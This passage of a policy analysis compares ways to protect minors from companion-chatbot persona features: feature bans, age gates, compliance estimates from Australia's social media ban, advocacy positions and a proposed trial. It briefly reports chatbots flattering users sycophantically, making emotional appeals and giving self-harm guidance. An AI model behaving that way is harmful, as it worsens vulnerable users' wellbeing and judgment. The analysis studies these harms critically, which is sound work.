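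These posts show the range of reactions but not how common each one is. Across their 30 cases, Do and colleagues found no reliable sign that changes aimed at children or other vulnerable groups caused stronger reactions, but only nine cases involved such groups, and teenagers may have complained somewhere other than Reddit.

### No one has measured wellbeing months later

The analysis by Do and colleagues stops 14 days after each change, and the Replika data stop after 26 days. In the analysis by Do and colleagues, signs of stress jumped and then declined slowly. But forum data become less useful with time, because people who have moved on stop posting, and people who are doing badly may stop too. None of these studies gave the same users a wellbeing questionnaire before a removal and again months later.

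No one knows whether teenagers who lose a chatbot companion recover within weeks, see more of their friends, or find another chatbot. They could plausibly benefit eventually, since a two-week break from AI assistants made adults less lonely in a trial by Zhao and colleagues. But those adults had agreed to a temporary break, and few of them were attached to a ChatGPT persona.

Researchers could use New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to find out. They have only a few weeks to get a baseline by surveying teenagers who use companion chatbots. They could then survey the same teenagers again in spring and autumn, along with similar teenagers in a state without such a law.

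### Proposals for gentler endings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts from five forums on AI relationships to find out what makes some endings easier. People who had ended the relationship themselves more often reached some closure. Those who believed the company could reverse its change to the companion often kept trying to repair it. One user, who repeatedly fed saved conversations into new chats, wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". However, people who choose to leave are probably readier to do so, which may explain much of the difference in closure.

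Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companies make endings explicit and help users turn towards other people. They illustrate this with designs for a companion drawn as a cloud, which suggests from the start that it won't last. When a user has reached out to a friend, the companion invites her to consider ending the chats and lists the social skills she has practised. The researchers present these designs to prompt discussion and did not test whether the designs reduce distress. A summary on OpenAI's forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists further recommendations from the paper, including advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and chat exports that people can read.

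**Advance notice** has the most direct support. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Gahui Kim and others in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. But losing a conversation is easier than losing a companion of two years. The companion app Soulmate gave about a week's notice before it closed in 2023, and most of the 58 users who answered a survey by Jaime Banks still experienced a serious loss, which they often compared to a death. Notice may also make some of the distress start earlier. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the final week.

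Character.AI tried **tapering**, but apparently no one has evaluated it. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that, after its two-hour daily limit for minors, the company let some of the heaviest users continue for several weeks with hour-long chats. If the company had randomly chosen which heavy users got the extra weeks, a short survey could have shown whether the extra time helped.

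**Exporting conversations** could help or harm users. A saved history lets them keep a record of a relationship that mattered to them, but it also gives them the material to rebuild the companion elsewhere. Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more when a company offered no practical support (49% more in odds, with an interval from 7% to 108%). At the rate they estimated, that gap would close in about ten days. Their category combined exports with refunds, farewells, access to older models and mental health resources, so the result doesn't show which of these helped. Companies that offer support may also handle closures better in other ways.

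The option to restore an old companion reduced expected mourning in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but the hope of restoration kept some Reddit users from moving on. Both findings make sense if the option helps only when it really exists. A company that has to remove a feature permanently should therefore say so plainly.

**Referral to people** is the least tested proposal, although it most directly addresses what a lonely teenager loses. One user who had quit a companion chatbot described what mattered most: "I did not stay alone in my own head with it". Before the change, a company could ask a teenager whom she would talk to instead, and give her a helpline number if she can't think of anyone.

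From 1 January, a farewell in which a character tells a minor it will miss her would break New York law, because it claims a feeling and a relationship. A company that wants its characters to say goodbye to minors must have them do so this month. After that, the company can still explain the change in its own name.

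## Feature bans and age gating compared

Lawmakers who want to protect minors from persona features have three main options: banning the features for all users, banning them for minors only, or excluding minors from the product. New York chose a ban for minors, while Character.AI excluded minors from open-ended chat without a law requiring it. None of the laws described above bans a list of features like New York's for users of every age, although China's rule against inducing emotional dependence covers adults too. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that other states could adopt New York's approach or California's when their legislatures return next year.

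### Six tests for three designs

| | Feature ban for all users | Feature ban for minors | Exclusion of minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it reaches | Everyone who uses a covered product | Minors the age check identifies, plus unverified adults if the restricted version is the default | Minors the age check identifies |
| Fall in exposure | Banned features only | Banned features only, for minors who don't evade the check | The whole product, for minors who don't evade the check |
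| Benefit lost | Warmth and some role play, for everyone | Warmth and some role play, mostly for minors | Everything the product offers minors |
| Privacy cost | None | An age check, at least for adults who want the full version | An age check for all users |
| Enforcement | Test the chatbot's replies | Test the replies and the age check | Test the age check and track where minors go |
| Effect on adults | Lose the features for good | Keep the features if they pass the check | Keep the product if they pass the check |

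A ban for all users reaches the most people because it doesn't depend on the birth date they enter. A 15-year-old on her father's account and a lonely 40-year-old both get the same plain chatbot. Inspectors can check compliance from any account. But adults who value a companion would lose it with no way to get it back, and some would grieve, as Replika's users did. The ban would also be the hardest to defend in a US court, since the First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech as well as to speak.

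The number of teenagers a rule affects also depends on which products it covers. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites Pew's finding that 9% of US teenagers used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. Excluding minors only from companion apps would leave most teenagers' chatbot use unchanged, while excluding them from every chatbot would also stop them from using chatbots for homework help. A feature ban avoids this problem because it can cover ChatGPT without barring anyone from using it.

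Users also report benefits from companion apps. In a Common Sense Media survey that JCOTS cites, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with the AI in real life. They may have overestimated how much the practice helped. A chatbot without humanlike features can also help a shy teenager rehearse a difficult conversation, so this use would survive a feature ban but not an age gate that excludes teenagers.

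### Who bears the errors of an age check

A ban for minors still depends on an age check, because the company has to decide who gets the full version. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies in New York will have to use several methods to check age, including one that doesn't rely on government identification, and then delete the age data. These requirements reduce the privacy risk but don't make the checks more accurate.

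The choice of default version affects how many minors get the full version and how many adults get the restricted one. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, everyone started with the full version, and the classifier missed 10,000 minors and restricted 45,000 adults. Now suppose everyone starts with the restricted version and must prove their age to get the full one. If 60% of adults do so, and 5% of minors get through with borrowed documents or an adult's help, 5,000 minors have the full version and 360,000 adults have the restricted one. In this example, the restricted default halves the number of minors with the full version but restricts eight times as many adults.

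Those adults could still use the chatbot for work, recipes or advice. If the law instead barred minors from the chatbot and required the same proof of age, the 360,000 adults could not use it at all. A strict default is therefore much easier to justify for a feature ban than for a ban on minors using the chatbot.

Teenagers also have less reason to evade a feature ban than full exclusion. A 14-year-old who wants help with an essay can get it from the restricted version, so only teenagers who want the persona gain anything by lying about their age. Under exclusion, any teenager who wants to use the chatbot has a reason to lie.

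JCOTS proposes a looser default, under which every chatbot would start without personal pronouns, simulated empathy or romantic conversation, and with limited sycophancy. Adults could unlock these features by creating an account, while minors' accounts would stay restricted unless a parent changed the settings. The commission doesn't recommend a particular age check. If a company only asked users to type their birth date, adults would give up little privacy, but minors could easily unlock everything. There is also little evidence for restricting pronouns.

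### A break-even calculation

Suppose all minors face the same harm to begin with. An age gate that removes all exposure for the share *g* of minors who comply, and changes nothing for the others, prevents a share *g* of the total harm. A feature ban that reaches a share *c* of minors and removes a fraction *f* of the harm for each of them prevents a share *c* × *f*. The ban therefore prevents more harm than the gate when *f* is greater than *g* / *c*.

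With the 27% compliance found in Australia and a ban that reaches 90% of minors, the ban prevents more harm than the age gate only if *f*, the share of harm it removes for each minor it reaches, exceeds 0.27 / 0.9, or 0.30. Among 1,000 minors, the gate would protect 270 completely. The ban would reach 900 and would prevent the same total harm if it removed 30% of the harm to each of them.

In *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) found that 63.8% of Australians aged 14 and 15 had used the banned platforms in the previous week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, about 27% of its would-be users had stopped. But use rises with age, which would make this figure too high. Comparing the younger group with Americans of the same age gives 35%.

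Later figures are much lower. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, reports adherence of about 25% four months after the ban began and about 5% two months later. According to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*, the official evaluation found that use fell only from 86% to 81%, implying that about 6% of users stopped. FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) reports that account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, a drop of about 19%. The account figure may be the better guide for companion apps, which depend more on accounts.

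| Basis for the compliance rate | *g* | *f* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Australian adherence after about six months | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fall in social media use in the official evaluation | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Fall in account ownership in the official evaluation | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Comparison with older Australians | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Comparison with Americans of the same age | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Twice the 27% | 0.54 | 0.60 |

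If compliance with the age gate doubled from 27% to 54%, a feature ban would have to remove more than 60% of the harm among the minors it reached to do better than the gate. If compliance reached 90%, the gate would prevent as much harm as a feature ban that removed all the harm among the minors it reached.

Compliance could plausibly double, because weak enforcement explains much of the low figure. In *Why Bans Fail*, 64% of the banned 14- and 15-year-olds had never had an account removed. One child interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how Australian children get around age checks, had given TikTok their real age and still kept the account. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile in which only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had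 been able to pass as over 16. Better enforcement might not be enough, because some adults help children get around the ban. A quarter of the teenagers who stayed on the platforms told Bursztyn and colleagues that a parent, older sibling or other adult had helped them sign up again after losing an account.

All these figures come from social media. For chatbots, Blake and colleagues say Character.AI's age limits are weakly enforced and easy to get around with a false age, but their evidence that minors still get in is anecdotal.

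### What fraction of the harm a feature ban might remove

The value of *f* is unknown because no trial has compared harm in teenagers using a chatbot with and without the banned features. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues allows a rough estimate for two related outcomes in adults. A warm style raised reliance by 2.71 points, and emotional conversations raised it by 8.61. If these effects add up, the style accounts for about 24% of the combined increase. For the intention to seek AI companionship, the increases were 5.83 and 7.50 points, which puts the style's share at about 44%.

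The break-even value of 0.30 lies between those percentages, so the choice between the gate and the ban can depend on which outcome a lawmaker cares about. One worried mainly about reliance might prefer the gate, and one worried about future demand for companions might prefer the ban. The percentages shouldn't be used as estimates of *f*, though, because neither outcome is a harm in itself and the warm chatbots were compared with unusually cold ones.

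The value of a feature ban also depends on the harm. Banning emotional appeals might prevent most of the guilt a teenager feels when she says goodbye to a chatbot, but banning chatbots from claiming to have feelings would do almost nothing to stop one from explaining how to self-harm.

The calculation also assumes that all minors are equally at risk. If the most attached teenagers are the most likely to lie about their age, 27% compliance might prevent only 15% of the harm, and *f* would need to exceed only 0.17. But the same teenagers might switch from a plain chatbot to a warmer one, which would make the feature ban less effective too.

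The comparison also depends on which uses each policy takes away from teenagers. If an age gate and a feature ban on a general-purpose assistant prevented the same amount of harm, the ban would be better, because teenagers could still use the assistant for other things. This advantage is smaller for an app that offers little except romantic role play.

### If teenagers move to less protected services

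An age gate can also push teenagers towards riskier products. Suppose 27% of minors stop using chatbots, but another 20% move to a service that is 1.5 times as harmful. The move adds 10% of the original harm, so the gate prevents only 17% of it, and the threshold that *f* must exceed falls from 0.30 to 0.19. If the new service were about 2.35 times as harmful, the gate would prevent no harm overall.

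Although these numbers are invented, the risk that minors will switch to other services is real. After Character.AI shut minors out of open-ended chat, smaller developers advertised replacements to them. Pureprofile's survey found that Australian children had switched to services such as Discord and YouTube Kids rather than going offline. Switching isn't always bad, since YouTube Kids may well be safer than what they used before.

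Excluding minors from ChatGPT could send a teenager in distress to a companion app, which would probably be much less likely to direct her to help. JCOTS describes a 2025 study in which researchers simulated adolescents in crisis to test 25 chatbots. General-purpose assistants gave specific referrals for help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion apps. All the assistants had an explicit policy on self-harm content, but fewer than half of the companion apps did.

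A feature ban can also displace teenagers. If it reached 80% of minors because 10% had moved to the riskier service, *f* would have to be about 0.28 for the ban to match the gate's 17%. That is close to the original 0.30, so displacement favours feature bans only if fewer teenagers switch services after a feature ban than after an age gate. This seems likely for teenagers who use chatbots mainly for homework, but not for those who want a companion.

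Regulators could try to block the alternatives. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) proposes requiring Apple and Google to remove apps that break the rules from their US stores, wherever the developer is based. She also suggests restricting payments, as the United States has done with online gambling. App stores supply most of the apps Americans use, so removing apps from them could stop many casual switchers, but a teenager could still open a companion website in a browser.

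### What policy organisations favour

The organisations that have taken positions disagree partly about who should bear the risk while the evidence is limited. The New York bill's sponsors and Common Sense Media wanted to restrict features immediately. Common Sense Media (2026) welcomed the bill's passage as "a model for other states to follow" and warned that chatbots can quickly turn from a homework helper into a sexualised relationship or a "suicide coach". A feature ban fits this concern because it is meant to keep the homework helper while preventing the harmful interactions.

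The sponsors' arguments are more about urgency. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez referred to "dozens of tragic, chatbot-related cases" in Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). Assembly Member Alex Bores said that legislators could no longer look New York parents in the eye and tell them "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The deaths are a strong reason to require better crisis safeguards, but a weaker one to prefer a feature ban to excluding minors, because nobody can tell from individual cases which features contributed.

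Bernstein wants companies to prove that their products are safe, as drug makers do. Under her public health framework, a new companion chatbot would need approval before launch, and its developer would have to show that it had adequate guardrails, didn't encourage excessive use and didn't displace human relationships. Regulators could recall products already on the market. She argues that laws described as bans for minors are really recalls, because a company can return once it has fixed the product. Bills that let minors use the product with a parent's consent don't count as recalls, in her view, because some children would still have access to an unsafe product.

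Bernstein doesn't choose between feature bans and exclusion in her framework. She gives both New York's bill and the GUARD Act, the federal bill to exclude minors from AI companions, as examples of recalls. The GUARD Act passed a Senate committee unanimously in April 2026, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). She also compares chatbots to cars that manufacturers repair with a remote software update. An update that removed harmful features but left the chatbot running would have much the same effect as a feature ban.

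The comparison with drugs is weakest on the standard of proof. Drug makers can test a medicine against a defined disease, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a chatbot displaces friendships, and a convincing trial with teenagers might take years. In the meantime, Bernstein's standard would exclude teenagers. She would probably accept this, since she argues that waiting allows more users to become attached and makes later changes more painful. A company that wanted teenagers back would also have a reason to pay for the missing research.

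JCOTS agrees that governments should act before the science is settled, but prefers regulating design to excluding users. It acknowledges that little evidence shows particular features cause harm across the population. It argues, however, that the extreme harms to some users justify precautions, and that waiting for conclusive evidence on social media delayed useful action for years. It also points out that age is a poor guide to maturity. A confident 14-year-old may need less protection than an isolated 19-year-old, which is one reason several of its proposals, including break reminders and an easy exit from conversations, apply to all ages.

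*Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give under-18s a chatbot without a persona by default, and only a verified guardian could change the setting. ARI notes that people tend to keep default settings, and argues that chatbots don't need a persona to provide information or help with creative work. This is mostly right, but the default may have a drawback, since adolescents in the study by Kim and colleagues liked and trusted the plainer chatbot less. ARI also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test how different response styles affect people, which could help define the default more precisely.

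The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposes both exclusion and much of New York's approach. It argues in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* that bans would cut young people off from tutoring, emotional support and a place to explore their personalities, and would force adults to prove their age. It prefers parental controls, because a feature that harms one child may help another. It also proposes an optional "child flag", which a parent would set once on a device to tell apps and websites that the user is a minor, without requiring chatbot companies to collect more personal data.

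The flag would be an easy improvement for families who use it, and it would avoid the errors of estimating age from faces. But it would do little for a teenager who has her own unflagged phone, or whose parents don't know that she confides in a chatbot. Parental controls can also expose a teenager's secrets, and ITIF itself warns that giving parents chat logs could endanger teenagers whose parents don't have their best interests in mind.

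ITIF is less convincing on sycophancy. It cites research by Cheng and colleagues showing that people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad, and treats this preference as a reason to keep them. But the same research found that sycophancy made people less willing to repair a relationship, so a teenager can prefer flattery and still be worse off for it. ITIF's objection that "sycophancy" is hard to define is stronger, and it applies directly to New York's law.

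### A trial that would compare the designs

Researchers could compare the designs directly, without having to guess *f*. They would need a company whose chatbot has persona features, and 13- to 17-year-olds who already use it. They would randomly assign each teenager to one of four groups:

- **Current product:** the chatbot stays as it is.
- **Ban for all users:** the chatbot becomes plain, and no age check can unlock the old version.
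- **Ban for minors:** the chatbot becomes plain, but anyone who passes an age check as an adult can unlock the old version.
- **Exclusion:** only people who pass an age check as adults can use the chatbot.

All three restricted groups could turn to other chatbots, and some teenagers would try to get past the age checks. The researchers shouldn't encourage this, but they should analyse all participants in the group they were first assigned to, even those who did. The results would then include the evasion and displacement that a government would also face. All the plain versions should be identical, with the same model, crisis safeguards and memory, so that differences between groups come from the rules.

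The main outcomes should be loneliness and emotional wellbeing. Researchers should also measure dependence, sleep, time with friends, schoolwork and whether teenagers feel they have someone to turn to. With the teenagers' permission, software on their devices could record time spent on every chatbot, because they might not report using a banned one. Weekly questions in the first month would capture distress after the change.

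The trial should last at least six months. Adherence to the Australian ban fell sharply between the fourth and sixth months, so a three-month trial could make exclusion look far more effective than it is. To reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 teenagers per group, or 6,280 across four groups. If they expected a fifth to drop out, they would have to recruit about 7,850.

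Randomising individuals would miss the influence of friends. A teenager may hear about a new companion app from a classmate, even though chatbots are less social than Instagram. Assigning whole schools to each condition would capture this influence, but the trial would need to be much larger. A separate trial with adults could measure how many refuse the age check and what they lose by refusing.

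Ethically, researchers shouldn't give anyone a warmer or more manipulative chatbot than they already use. Researchers can justify leaving one group with the current product only while there is real doubt about whether the restrictions help, and they should offer that group the plain version at the end. Teenagers who lose access need advance notice and a person they can contact. An independent board should review the results during the trial and stop any condition that is clearly doing harm.

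Recruitment is a harder problem. Researchers would normally need a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement, but asking a parent could reveal that a child has been confiding in a chatbot. Leaving these teenagers out would protect their privacy, but the study would then miss some of those whom parental controls are least likely to help. Researchers would probably have to exclude teenagers in an acute crisis too, so the results might not apply to those at greatest risk.

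The trial couldn't take place in New York after 1 January, because the company would be giving features the law forbids to some users it knows are minors. The trial would also be too small to measure very rare harms. JCOTS recommends that companies report serious incidents to state health agencies, which could help identify such harms. A federal bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. That would be long enough to follow 13-year-olds until they turn 17, but the bill would also block states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers.
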